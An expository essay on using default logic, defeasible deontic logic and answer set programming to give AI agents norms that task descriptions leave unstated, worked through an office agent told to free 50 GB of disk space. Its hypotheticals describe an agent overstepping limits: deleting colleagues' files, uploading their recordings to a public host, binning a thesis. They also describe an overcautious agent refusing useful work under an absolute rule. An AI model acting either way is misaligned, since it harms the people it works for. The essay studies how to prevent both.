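# Defeasible deontic and default logics for giving artificial agents unstated norms

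## What a task description leaves out, and why fixed rules do not fill the gap

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition. In a defeasible deontic logic, stronger rules can override weaker ones. Default logic is a more general system whose rules yield conclusions unless known information conflicts with them. Researchers have proposed both kinds of logic for giving artificial agents the norms that task descriptions leave out. A norm here is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often only under a condition.

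People who assign a task leave most of the relevant norms unstated because a human assistant would already know them. The proposal is to give an artificial agent these norms as background norms, which apply to its tasks even though no task author writes them down. The agent's norm base is the full set of these norms, with any priorities among them. It is still unclear whether anyone can make a norm base complete enough to be useful.

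### Fifty gigabytes on a shared disk

Take an office agent with full access to a shared disk and a one-line instruction: free 50 GB. (The case has an ancestor in Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, where a software robot meets a disk-usage target by deleting irreplaceable files.) The instruction mentions no owners and no laws. The quickest way to carry it out is to delete the largest files first, whoever needs them. Had anyone asked the office what else it expected, the answer would have included at least this much:

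- n1: The agent must not delete a colleague's file.
- n2: The agent may delete a temporary file, as an exception to n1.
- n3: The agent must not delete a file under legal hold, meaning one that the company has to preserve for a lawsuit or an investigation. This overrides n2.
- n4: The agent must delete personal data past its retention date.
- n5: If the agent has deleted a file in breach of n1 or n3, it must restore the file and tell the owner.

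Suppose a programmer gives the agent only n1 and makes it absolute. Shared disks fill up with installer caches, autosave copies and abandoned exports, and the agent may not touch nearly all of these files because they list a colleague as owner. If the clutter comes to 60 GB and the agent's own files to 2 GB, the agent has to refuse a job that every owner would have been glad to see done. It also has to leave expired personal data in place, which n4 forbids. The absolute rule makes the agent safe in one sense, but too limited for people to keep using it for long.

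A programmer can add exceptions to a rule, but those exceptions can need exceptions of their own. Suppose an agent must not delete a colleague's file unless it is temporary. Even a temporary file should be kept if it is under legal hold or open in a running program. If the owner asked for the deletion, the agent may delete the file even if it isn't temporary, unless the request came from a hijacked account. The programmer can list only the exceptions they think of, so the rule may still miss some.

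In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" for the difficulty of listing every condition a rule depends on. A rule for crossing a river by rowboat, for example, has to require oars, then rowlocks, then oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and after any number of such additions "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". McCarthy also imagined a puzzle-solver who first proposes crossing by a bridge that nobody mentioned and then, when shown the boat solution, objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. Norms raise the same problem, and Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), judge it difficult, if not impossible, to state all the exceptions to our normative beliefs up front.

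Even a complete list of exceptions would work badly. If n1 holds only for files that are not temporary, not open to deletion at the owner's request, and so on through twenty clauses, the agent has to establish all twenty negatives before it can conclude that a deletion is forbidden. An agent that has checked nothing could not derive the prohibition, even though a prohibition is most useful when the agent knows least.

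McCarthy's remedy was to add a general exception to the rule. A boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the reasoner assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. In that form, n1 forbids deleting a colleague's file unless something exempts the file. The agent assumes there is no exemption unless its facts establish one, so a file it has not examined stays protected. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

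### Conclusions that new facts withdraw

Ordinary mathematical logic cannot accommodate "unless something exempts it", because it is monotonic, meaning that more information can add conclusions but never remove one. A ⊢ q means that q follows from the set of sentences A. If A ⊢ q, and B contains everything in A, then B ⊢ q. This holds because a proof from A uses only sentences in A, so the same proof works from B. Monotonicity suits mathematics, since a theorem should remain proved when somebody proves another.

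The office agent needs something else. Here is what should happen as it learns more about one file, a large export on the shared disk:

| What the agent knows | Norms that apply | Conclusion about deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague owns the file | n1 | Forbidden |
| The file is also temporary | n1, n2 | Permitted |
| The file is also under legal hold | n1, n2, n3 | Forbidden |

Each row contains all the facts of the row above it, yet the conclusion flips twice. This reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can make us withdraw an earlier conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the standard example of Tweety the bird. We presume that Tweety flies until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. In a monotonic logic, the first conclusion about the export would still hold in the second row, alongside its negation, and in classical logic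 a contradiction implies every sentence.

In the table, only the facts change and the norms stay the same, but adding a norm can also remove a conclusion. Olson and colleagues begin with a patient, Karli, who tells an agent not to share her medical records. Later, once married, she says that it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. The agent can then no longer conclude from her first statement that it must keep her prescriptions from him.

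McCarthy considered assigning a probability to each exemption but thought this missed how people reason. We settle on the normal reading, with no bridge and no monster, before we think of such possibilities, so there is nothing yet to assign a probability to. That is a good answer for exemptions nobody has thought of. It is weaker for legal holds, because an office could count how many of its files are affected and use that to decide how carefully to check for holds before deleting anything.

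Checking for exceptions before acting matters because withdrawing a conclusion does not restore a deleted file. An agent that stops reading at the second row deletes the export and learns of the hold afterwards. McCarthy noted that a program could act on such a conjecture at once or first search for facts that might overturn it. The logic supports the conjecture, but how long to search is a separate decision, and it may be the more important one when the act is irreversible.

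### Obligation, prohibition and two kinds of permission

Deontic logicians write O*d* for "it is obligatory that *d*". If *d* means "the agent deletes a certain file", a prohibition on deleting it is O¬*d*, an obligation not to delete it, where ¬ means "not". Norm n4 imposes an obligation, while n1 and n3 impose prohibitions. Norm n5 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only when another norm is violated.

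The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, distinguished two senses of permission. An act is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it. It is strongly permitted if it is also "subject to norm", which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. Von Wright's reason for the distinction applies directly to agents. Nobody can list all conceivable acts, because new skills and institutions keep producing new ones (his example is getting drunk, which he said was impossible before the discovery of distilling). Every authority will therefore leave many acts unconsidered, and it would be misleading to say it has allowed them.

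On the shared disk, compressing a colleague's file is weakly permitted, since none of the five norms mentions compression. Deleting a temporary file that is not under hold is strongly permitted, because n2 permits it. A strong permission can defeat a prohibition, as n2 defeats n1, but a weak permission cannot defeat anything because it is only the absence of a prohibition.

A weak permission can also arise by accident. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another obliges them to enter in an emergency, with no ranking between the two. Their logic is cautious and derives neither the prohibition nor the obligation, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. The same happens in the office with a file of expired personal data under legal hold.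 n3 forbids deleting the file, n4 requires it, and no one has specified which prevails. Deleting the file is then weakly permitted, even though the office's lawyers would not have agreed to it.

All of these norms depend on words such as "delete" and "temporary", so they need constitutive norms to specify what those words cover. Constitutive norms have the form "in context *c*, A counts as B". *Social rules for agent systems* (2020) gives everyday examples: an electric bike counts as a bike, and pushing the "buy" button in a web shop counts as accepting the terms of sale. *Legal Requirements Analysis* (2023) says such norms have no deontic content because they introduce no obligation, prohibition or permission. But they affect whether other norms are breached. If moving a file to the bin does not count as deleting it, an agent can bin a colleague's thesis without breaching n1. *Reinforcement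 Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) defines a normative system as constitutive norms, regulative norms (the ones that oblige, forbid or permit) and a priority relation for conflicts. Five sentences about deletion are therefore only part of the norm base an office would have to write.

A closure assumption determines how the agent treats acts that no norm covers. Under what Olson and colleagues call permissive closure, an act is allowed unless the agent can prove it forbidden, which turns weak permission into a working rule. Under prohibitive closure, an act is forbidden unless the agent can prove it allowed. Olson and colleagues would choose between them by the kind of act, using prohibitive closure for sharing sensitive information and permissive closure for walking or sitting.

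Von Wright showed that prohibitive closure, the principle that "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", breaks down if it covers omissions as well as acts. If no norm mentioned compression, compressing a file and leaving it uncompressed would both be forbidden, and the agent could not comply. The principle must cover only acts, so that an agent without permission to act may always refrain. Both prohibitive closure and its permissive counterpart are nonmonotonic, because a new norm can remove a conclusion drawn from the absence of one.

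### Where standard deontic logic breaks

The best-known formal system in the field cannot hold these norms. Standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out in detail, consists of classical propositional logic, the operator O, and three further principles:

- If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*).
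- Obligations never conflict: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*.
- Whatever the logic proves is obligatory.

Permission is simply the absence of a contrary obligation, so P*d* abbreviates ¬O¬*d*.

For a colleague's temporary file, n1 gives O¬*d* and n2 gives P*d*, which is ¬O¬*d*. The office meant n2 as an exception to n1, but the two conclusions contradict each other. Because the system is monotonic, no further fact about the file can remove the contradiction.

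Fixed rules also fail when norms conflict. For expired personal data under hold, n3 and n4 give O¬*d* and O*d*, which the second principle rules out. Dropping that principle makes the problem worse, because the remaining rules then combine the two obligations into O(*d* and ¬*d*). A contradiction implies everything, and under these rules whatever an obligatory thing implies is also obligatory, so O*q* follows for any *q*. Logicians call this deontic explosion, and it means that one badly labelled file would oblige the agent to wipe the disk.

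Some logicians prevent the explosion by permanently giving up another principle, but they lose ordinary inferences as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones, and who also ought to visit Tom and, if visiting, to hand over a letter. In the weakened logics, it no longer follows that this person ought to hand over the letter, although the letter has nothing to do with Jones. Nonmonotonic systems can preserve such inferences because they suspend a principle only for the obligations that conflict.

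### What inference can and cannot supply

With a suitable logic, a short norm base can cover a disk of 200,000 files without anyone having to rule on each file. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, credits deontic logic with determining what an agent ought to do even where no one has stated it. Suppose the norm base contains n1 and a constitutive norm by which overwriting the only copy of a file counts as deleting it. Then the agent can conclude that it must not save its compressed archive over a colleague's only copy of last year's accounts, even though no one wrote a norm about archives or accounts. An auditor can check each step of the derivation.

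But the inference needs premises. Suppose the agent frees the 50 GB by moving a colleague's video recordings to a free public file host. It has deleted nothing, the recordings are neither temporary nor under hold, and the five norms don't mention confidentiality, so the transfer is allowed under permissive closure. No rule of inference will produce the missing norm, because nothing in the other five implies it.

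Alcaraz reports that people who want to use such systems often have to write the norms by hand. It may be even harder to find the reasons that suspend a norm, such as n2, and the further reasons that reinstate it, such as n3. A norm stated in plain words also doesn't settle what its author wanted. When Karli says "do not share my medical records", an agent may infer that she would object if it told her mother about a prescription. Olson and colleagues call that inference an estimation, because Karli may have no objection and may simply never have mentioned the exception.

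## Writing background norms as default rules

A programmer can write each norm as a rule that allows for exceptions, and default logic is the oldest well-developed way to do this. Reiter (1979) set it out in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a technical report that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the following year. Reiter wanted a logic for reasoning with incomplete knowledge of the world. Other researchers later applied it to norms.

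### The form of a default

A default, written α : β / γ, has a prerequisite α, a justification β and a conclusion γ. It lets the reasoner conclude γ if α is established and nothing established contradicts β. A default may have several justifications, each of which must pass this test separately. The reasoner does not have to prove β, and does not come to believe it by using the default.

In a normal default, the justification is the same as the conclusion. "Birds fly" becomes *bird : flies / flies*, so a bird is presumed to fly unless something shows that it doesn't. In a semi-normal default, the justification implies the conclusion but adds a further condition, which can state an exception.

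For a single file on the shared disk, let C mean that a colleague owns it, T that it is temporary, H that it is under legal hold and X that it contains personal data past its retention date. Let F mean that deleting it is forbidden, P that deleting it is permitted and M that the agent must delete it. F excludes both P and M. The first four norms are then:

- n1: C : F ∧ ¬T / F
- n2: T : P ∧ ¬H / P
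- n3: H : F / F
- n4: X : M / M

The default for n1 applies to a colleague's file unless something shows that the file is temporary. An agent that has checked only who owns the file can therefore derive the prohibition.

If n1 and n2 were both normal defaults, a temporary file would trigger both, and nothing in the rules would mark n2 as the exception. The semi-normal form avoids this, but the rule writer has to put every exception into the justification of the rule it limits. With McCarthy's general exception, the rule writer can use ¬Exempt in place of ¬T and state separately that temporary files are exempt. Adding an exception then requires a new statement about what is exempt, but no change to n1.

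### Extensions as fixed points

TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) raises a question about the consistency test: "Consistent with what?" The justification must be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up accepting, which depends in turn on which defaults apply. Testing it against the initial facts alone isn't enough, because another default may later contradict it.

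Reiter's solution was to guess the final set of beliefs and then check the guess. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (Castro, Cassano and colleagues, 2019) restates the definition. Given a set of facts W, a set of defaults and a guess S, Γ(S) is the smallest set that contains W, everything that follows from its own members by classical logic, and the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in Γ(S) and whose justification's negation is not in S. A guess E passes the check, and is called an extension, if E = Γ(E).

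For an ordinary file belonging to a colleague, W contains C. Here are three guesses, leaving out the logical consequences of each:

| Guess S | What Γ(S) contains | Is S an extension? |
|---|---|---|
| C | C, F | No, because n1 still applies |
| C, ¬F | C | No, because nothing supports ¬F |
| C, F | C, F | Yes |

The agent has one extension, in which deletion is forbidden. If the file is also temporary, W contains T, which contradicts the justification of n1. Only n2 applies, so the single extension contains P. If the file is also under hold, H blocks n2, and n3 puts F back in the extension. The three results match the table of conclusions an office would want.

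Some sets of defaults have no extension. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) includes an example that has this problem under Reiter's definition. An office version would be three rules written by three departments: archive a file unless you have to compress it, compress it unless you have to move it, and move it unless you have to archive it. If the agent accepts only the first rule, nothing blocks the second, so it has to accept that too, and then the first loses its justification. Every other choice of rules fails in a similar way. A large norm base with several authors could easily contain such a loop.

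Castro and colleagues describe two ways to guarantee that a set of defaults has an extension. The first, which they adopt, is to use only normal defaults, which Reiter proved always have at least one. The second is to change the definition of an extension. Under Witold Łukaszewicz's definition, a default cannot be applied if it would contradict a justification already relied on. The three departments' rules then have three extensions, each containing one instruction. The second approach is more convenient for norms with exceptions, since n1 and n2 are not normal.

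### Two extensions for one file

Suppose a colleague's file contains expired personal data and is neither temporary nor under hold, so W contains C and X. If the agent applies n1 first, it concludes F, which rules out M, so n4 no longer applies. If it applies n4 first, it concludes M, which rules out F, so n1 no longer applies. Both results pass the fixed-point test. A set with neither F nor M fails because a default still applies, and a set with both is inconsistent. The file therefore has two extensions, one that forbids the agent to delete it and one that requires the agent to delete it.

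A conclusion holds on a credulous reading if it belongs to at least one extension, and on a sceptical reading only if it belongs to all of them. The credulous agent accepts that it must delete the file and that it must not, but it does not combine these into an obligation to do both, because no extension contains both. It has a norm supporting each course and still has to choose between them. The sceptical agent accepts neither conclusion and can infer only that one of the two holds.

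The sceptical agent's next action depends on its closure assumption. With permissive closure, it may delete the file, through the same kind of accidental weak permission that arises when n3 and n4 clash. With prohibitive closure, it leaves the file alone and n4 unfulfilled, which is easier to correct later than a deletion. In either case, an agent that computes both extensions has found the conflict and could ask a person before acting, whereas one that stops at the first extension would miss the conflict.

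### Horty's account of norms as defaults

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in the 1970s that moral conflicts are possible, against the principle of standard deontic logic that obligations never clash. He only sketched an alternative, in which, roughly, something ought to be done if some consistent selection of the commands in force requires it. *Deontic Logic as Founded on Nonmonotonic Logic* (Horty, 1993) reproduces this account in default logic. Each command *b* becomes a default with no prerequisite, : *b* / *b*, and *a* ought to be done if *a* is in some extension.

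The defaults here conclude that something is done, and it ought to be done if at least one extension contains it. With *d* for deleting the expired file, n1 gives : ¬*d* / ¬*d* and n4 gives : *d* / *d*. One extension contains *d* and the other contains ¬*d*, so O*d* and O¬*d* both hold. No extension contains both *d* and ¬*d*, so there is no deontic explosion.

Default rules also preserve useful inferences. Suppose the office amends n4 so that the agent may either delete expired personal data or anonymise it. One default now supports "delete or anonymise" and the other supports "do not delete". These are consistent, so the single extension contains both, and therefore "anonymise" as well. The agent ought to anonymise the file, which is probably what the office would have said if asked.

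In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty (2012) turned this into a general theory of how reasons support actions and conclusions. A default provides a reason, and some defaults have priority over others. The agent looks for a set of defaults that it can stand by, made up of exactly those that pass three tests:

- The facts and the conclusions already accepted trigger the default, meaning that they establish its prerequisite.
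- Nothing accepted contradicts its conclusion.
- No triggered default of higher priority contradicts its conclusion.

If n1 to n3 are normal defaults ranked n1 < n2 < n3, the temporary file triggers n1 and n2. Since n2 ranks higher, n1 fails the third test, and deletion is permitted. A legal hold triggers n3, which defeats n2. The author no longer has to write exceptions into n1 but must rank the norms. Defeasible deontic logic uses a similar ranking, called the superiority relation.

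Priorities also solve a problem with closure assumptions. Permissive closure, written as a normal default, is : P / P. For an ordinary file belonging to a colleague, this default conflicts with n1, and with no priority between them, it produces a second extension in which deletion is permitted. The closure assumption must therefore rank below every norm in the base.

In Horty's theory, one default can also exclude another without supporting the opposite conclusion. For example, a colleague's request to delete a file is a reason to delete it. If the agent learns that someone has hijacked the colleague's account, the request no longer counts as a reason, but the hijacking is not a reason to keep the file. Defeaters play a similar role in defeasible deontic logic. The priorities among defaults can themselves be conclusions of defaults, so a company policy that legal duties outrank housekeeping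 rules could settle many rankings at once.

### Objections to the default account

The most technical objection is that Horty's early approach works only for unconditional norms. Conditional norms need facts to trigger them, and an extension contains the facts as well as the conclusions. If everything in the extension ought to be the case, then a colleague ought to own the file. If the agent has already deleted the file, *d* is a fact, so the agent ought to have deleted it. The default for n1 also no longer applies, so an agent reasoning this way could never recognise its own violations.

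One obvious repair is to stop counting facts as obligations, which means that a premise no longer automatically follows from itself in this logic. The other is to put the obligation into the conclusion of the default, so that n1 concludes O¬*d* instead of Horty's ¬*d*. "The agent deleted the file" and "the agent must not delete the file" are then consistent, as they should be. The letters F, P and M above follow this second repair. It lets us keep standard deontic logic as the underlying logic, since the consistency tests prevent the defaults from producing contradictory obligations. The objection seems right about the early formulation, but it does not apply to the use of defaults for norms in general.

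Jonathan Dancy argues that the same consideration can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason at all in another. If so, perhaps no general norms could capture our reasons. Horty replies that defaults are general rules whose force already varies with context. For example, one general rule makes the colleague's request count as a reason, and another stops it from counting when someone has hijacked the account. This answers the objection to general norms, but it does not solve the qualification problem, which is a more serious difficulty for an artificial agent.

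Priorities compare defaults in pairs, so ten minor reasons together never outweigh a major one. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, treat this as a separate topic called "reason accrual". An office might want ten minor reasons to prevail in some cases but not in others. For example, ten people's wish for disk space should not outweigh a legal hold.

### Answer set programming

Answer set programming is the practical relative of default logic. Its rules look much like defaults, and efficient solvers for them already exist. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use it to encode norms. A rule `h :- a, not b.` means that h holds if a holds and there is no evidence for b. This use of `not` is negation as failure, and the rule corresponds to the default *a* : ¬*b* / *h*. Here is a program for n1 to n3, in which `forbidden` and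 `permitted` refer to deletion:

```
forbidden(F) :- colleagues(F), not temporary(F).
permitted(F) :- temporary(F), not held(F).
forbidden(F) :- held(F).
```

The solver looks for answer sets, also called stable models, by testing guesses, as with extensions. For each guess, it keeps only the rules whose conditions the guess meets. The guess is an answer set if it satisfies all of these rules and no proper subset of it does. Suppose a colleague owns a report, a temporary cache file and a temporary export under legal hold. The program has one answer set, in which deleting the report or the export is forbidden and deleting the cache file is permitted.

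But this program has a dangerous gap. The second rule permits the deletion of a temporary file when the agent has no evidence of a hold, and an agent that never opened the register of holds has no such evidence. Answer set programming offers a second kind of negation for this purpose. `-held(F)` requires the agent to establish that the file is not under hold. A safer version is:

```
permitted(F) :- temporary(F), -held(F).
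forbidden(F) :- colleagues(F), not permitted(F).
forbidden(F) :- held(F).
```

A colleague's temporary file now stays protected until the agent has looked it up in the register. This requires one lookup per temporary file, but it means the prohibition holds when the agent doesn't know whether the permission applies. The author can also add another exception by writing a new rule for `permitted`, without editing the prohibition.

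These rules determine what is forbidden, but they do not let the agent weigh one violation against another. Weak constraints do. An ordinary constraint eliminates any answer set that breaks it. A weak constraint only adds a penalty, and the solver prefers the answer sets with the lowest penalties. Each weak constraint carries a weight and a level. Weights at the same level add up, while a lower penalty at a higher level wins whatever happens below it. A program that chooses which files to delete could contain:

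```
delete(F) v -delete(F) :- file(F).
:- held(F), delete(F).
:~ colleagues(F), not temporary(F), delete(F). [1:2]
:~ expired(F), -delete(F). [1:2]
```

The first line lets the agent delete each file or keep it. The second enforces n3 without exception, and the last two encode n1 and n4 with weight 1 at level 2. A colleague's file of expired personal data incurs a penalty of 1 whether the agent deletes it or not, so there are two optimal answer sets, which correspond to the two extensions. If the file is also under hold, the agent keeps it and incurs the penalty for violating n4.

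Hatschka and colleagues use a different encoding, which penalises any answer set that lacks an obligation it ought to contain. In their version of a dilemma from Plato, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but a child needs to go to hospital. The duty to help the child is at level 3 and the promise at level 2. The program's single answer set contains the duty to help and omits the duty to meet the friend, which incurs a penalty. This gives the right action, but deriving a later duty to apologise to the friend would require a further rule triggered by the missed dinner. Their scheme has a form for such contrary-to-duty obligations.

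They also give a procedure for turning stated preferences into levels. Norms that outrank nothing get level 2. The procedure then removes these norms, gives level 3 to those that outrank nothing among the rest, and continues upwards. It requires that the preferences contain no cycles. As a side effect, it ranks norms that nobody has compared. If n3 outranks n2, and n2 outranks n1, then n3 gets level 4. A confidentiality norm that the office has not yet ranked gets level 2, so it loses to n2 and n3 even though nobody has compared it with either. An office that adopted this procedure would want to review the resulting levels as well as its stated preferences.

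Weights are one way to handle the problem of accrual. If three lesser obligations should together count as much as a fourth, Hatschka and colleagues give each of the three a weight of *k* and the fourth a weight of 3*k*. The weights still have to be set, however, and a wrong one can let enough small benefits outweigh a serious violation. Absolute constraints avoid such trade-offs, but if two of them conflict, the program has no answer set and the agent has no course of action.

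### The cost of default reasoning

In the worst case, default reasoning is harder than ordinary propositional reasoning. Deciding whether a conclusion belongs to some extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether it belongs to every extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Both classes are one level above NP, which contains the satisfiability problem for propositional logic. The extra level arises because the reasoner has to search for a suitable set of defaults and also perform consistency tests that are themselves hard. With first-order formulas, no general procedure can confirm every correct default conclusion.

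Answer set programs are somewhat easier. Deciding whether a program has an answer set is NP-complete if its rules have no variables and no "or" in their conclusions. If the program also has no loops through `not`, it has at most one answer set, and a solver can compute it in polynomial time. Both versions of n1 to n3 are in this class. On a disk with 200,000 files, three rules give at most 600,000 instances, which a solver can work through in order.

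Conflicts increase the amount of computation. Thirty files that each have two extensions give 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. If the files do not affect one another, the agent can treat each one separately and consider two possibilities thirty times. It loses this advantage when one decision constrains another, for example when it has to free exactly enough space while violating as few norms as possible. The amount of computation therefore depends less on the number of norms than on how many conflicts the author leaves unresolved and how closely the task links them. Writing norms carefully is a better response to the worst-case results than giving up on defaults.

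### Proofs that carry their conditions

Solvers return answer sets, but an auditor may want a proof that a particular norm applied. Piazza and Sabatini provide such proofs using what they call controlled sequents. A sequent Γ ⊢ Δ means that the assumptions in Γ together imply at least one formula in Δ. Piazza and Sabatini attach to each sequent a collection of conditions that the assumptions must establish and a collection of constraints that they must not. For n1, the condition is that a colleague owns the file. The constraints are that the file is temporary and that the agent ought to delete it.

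A derivation may use the rule for n1 whenever it has derived the condition, but it counts as a proof only if every step respects the attached collections; otherwise it is a "paraproof". Adding the assumption that the file is temporary changes the derivation of the prohibition from a proof into a paraproof. The auditor can see which constraint failed. In the conflict between n1 and n4, the agent can prove each obligation separately, but a derivation that joins them is a paraproof. Piazza and Sabatini give the same treatment to Plato's Euthyphro, who cannot be obliged both to prosecute his father and not to dishonour him.

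The calculus keeps facts, obligations and permissions separate, so a fact never becomes an obligation merely because it is true. It also lets default beliefs about facts trigger norms. In one example, Mary is an adult, so by default she has a job, and so she ought to file an income-tax form. If she is a university student, the default about her job no longer applies, and neither does the obligation to file. An office agent needs this kind of reasoning whenever it infers from a folder's name that the files inside are temporary.

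Piazza and Sabatini prove that their calculus derives an obligation or permission exactly when it belongs to at least one extension, under a version of Łukaszewicz's definition of an extension. Its conclusions are therefore credulous, which they defend as necessary for norms. They argue that a sceptical approach "would unduly inhibit normative inference" by excluding viable obligations too early. The expired file example partly supports them, since a sceptical agent drops both n1 and n4 just when it needs to know that both apply.

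Credulous reasoning needs a limit when it guides action, because an agent that treats the first extension it finds as sufficient authority could delete the expired file and cite n4 as support. One cautious policy would be to perform an act only if every extension allows it. Like prohibitive closure, this policy has to be limited to acts. n4 forbids keeping the file, so a policy that also covered omissions would rule out both deleting the file and keeping it.

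Their credulous approach also makes it harder to revise a norm base by adding norms. They prove that adding a norm never destroys an existing extension, though it may enlarge one. If the office starts with n1 alone and later adds n2, the agent can still derive the original prohibition for a temporary file. Somebody has to add the exception to n1 as a constraint to block that derivation. To let specific norms override general ones, Piazza and Sabatini compare norms in pairs and write the specific norm's conditions into the general one. A base of 200 norms has 19,900 pairs, so an office using this method would need software to find the pairs that matter and somebody to decide how to handle them.

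## Writing background norms in defeasible deontic logic

The answer set program for n1 to n3 gives the right verdicts, but its author has to build the order of precedence into the conditions of the rules. Defeasible deontic logic keeps the norms as separate rules and records their precedence in a separate list. Its language is much less expressive than that of default logic, which is a large part of why its conclusions take so little computation.

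*Houdini (unchained)* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) traces the logic to the philosopher Donald Nute, who set out a defeasible logic for facts in a 1994 handbook chapter and a version with deontic operators in 1998. The basic logic generalises inheritance networks, diagrams in which penguins inherit the properties of birds except where a more specific link overrides them. The more specific link wins automatically in those networks, whereas in defeasible logic whoever writes the rules also ranks them, as Maher points out in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*. In 2008 Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo combined obligations with an agent's beliefs and intentions, and their later work with two colleagues on weak and strong permission added rules that grant permissions. Researchers have since used the logic to restrain artificial agents, including a program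 that plays Pac-Man (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*) and a simulated robot arm (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026, *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*).

### The parts of a theory

A defeasible theory has four parts:

- F, the facts of the case, such as who owns the file.
- R_C, the constitutive rules.
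- R_O, the regulative rules, which oblige, forbid or permit.
- \>, the superiority relation, a list of pairs. If r > s, then r prevails when both rules apply and their conclusions conflict.

The facts change from file to file. The other three parts are the norm base.

Each rule has one of three arrows. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions, such as "emus are birds". A defeasible rule (⇒), such as "birds fly", gives its conclusion unless something at least as strong opposes it. A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion. Maher's example is that a heavy animal might not be able to fly. Being heavy doesn't prove that a bird can't fly, but it stops us from concluding that it does.

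Here are the first four office norms, where the O after an arrow marks a regulative rule:

```
n1:  colleagues  ⇒O  ¬delete
n2:  temporary   ⇝O   delete
n3:  held        ⇒O  ¬delete
n4:  expired     ⇒O   delete

n3 > n2
```

The exception n2 has to be a defeater because the office wants to allow the deletion of temporary files without requiring it. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a traffic light where drivers must not make a U-turn unless a sign permits it. If the exception were an ordinary obligation rule ranked above the prohibition, every driver who saw the sign would have a duty to make a U-turn. If the office made the same mistake with n2, its agent would conclude that it must delete every cache on the disk.

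Although legal holds are serious, n3 works better as a defeasible rule with the right priorities than as a strict rule. If n3 were strict, nobody could add an exception for a hold that a court has lifted on part of the material. Making it strict also wouldn't always stop competing rules from blocking it. Maher notes that a strict rule behaves like a defeasible one when its conditions are only defeasibly established, as they would be if the agent inferred the hold from a folder's name.

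### When the theory proves an obligation

A rule is applicable if all its conditions hold. The reasoner discards it if at least one condition fails. Write R[q] for the regulative rules that conclude q, and +∂O q for "the theory proves, defeasibly, that q is obligatory". Leaving aside obligations that follow from strict rules alone or that somebody has entered as facts, the condition is:

```
+∂O q  if
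   there is an r in R[q], not a defeater, that is applicable, and
   for every s in R[¬q]:
        s is discarded, or
        there is an applicable t in R[q] with t > s
```

If s is a defeater, t must not be one. In words, an obligation needs an applicable rule in its favour, and every rule against it must either fail to apply or lose to a stronger rule that does apply. Neufeld and colleagues describe this as a three-phase argument in which one party makes a case, another raises every available objection, and the first has to answer each one. The tag −∂O q means that the reasoner has shown that the obligation q can't be established this way.

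The condition prevents deontic explosion. Suppose a theory proved both that the agent must delete a file and that it must not. Each applicable rule for deletion would need a stronger applicable rule against it, which would need a still stronger one for deletion, and so on. With finitely many rules, the chain would eventually repeat a rule, creating a cycle in the superiority relation, which the logic forbids. So no theory proves both, provided its facts don't already conflict.

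### Three files

The question for each file is whether the theory proves +∂O ¬delete. All three belong to a colleague.

| Step | Ordinary file | Temporary file | Temporary file under legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | colleagues | colleagues, temporary | colleagues, temporary, held |
| Applicable rules for ¬delete | n1 | n1 | n1, n3 |
| Rules for delete that the reasoner discards | n2, n4 | n4 | n4 |
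| Rules for delete that still object | None | n2 | n2 |
| Stronger applicable rule that answers n2 | None needed | None, because n3 does not apply and n1 does not outrank n2 | n3 |
| Conclusion | +∂O ¬delete | −∂O ¬delete | +∂O ¬delete |
| In words | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden |

In the last column n1 is still applicable, and it could support the conclusion while n3 defeats the objection. Rules with the same conclusion can defeat objections together. Maher illustrates this with the platypus, which is a monotreme and has fur (two reasons to call it a mammal) but lays eggs and has a bill (two reasons not to). If being a monotreme outranks laying eggs, and having fur outranks having a bill, it follows that the platypus is a mammal, although no single rule defeats both objections.

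Both n1 and n4 apply to a colleague's file of expired personal data. Neither outranks the other, so the theory proves neither obligation. Default logic gives two extensions in this case, but in defeasible logic the two rules block each other, which Nute regarded as the central difference between the two systems. The agent gets a single answer at once, but it can't tell from that answer alone that two norms conflict.

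As in the first answer set program, if nobody has checked the register of holds, the reasoner proceeds as if there were no hold. Adding a second condition, `¬held`, to n2 fixes this, because somebody then has to enter `¬held` as a fact before the exception can apply.

### Binning a thesis

Suppose an agent can put a colleague's thesis in a bin that empties itself every night, which would delete the thesis. Rule n1 forbids deleting it, but as long as no rule mentions binning, the theory proves −∂O ¬bin, meaning that an obligation not to bin the thesis can't be derived. The agent therefore has no reason not to bin it.

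The obvious way to write the missing constitutive norm is `bin →C delete`, but this only lets the agent conclude, once the file is in the bin, that it has deleted something. Neufeld and colleagues turn the norm round so that a prohibition on the abstract act passes down to the concrete one:

```
c1:  empties_nightly, O(¬delete)  ⇒O  ¬bin
```

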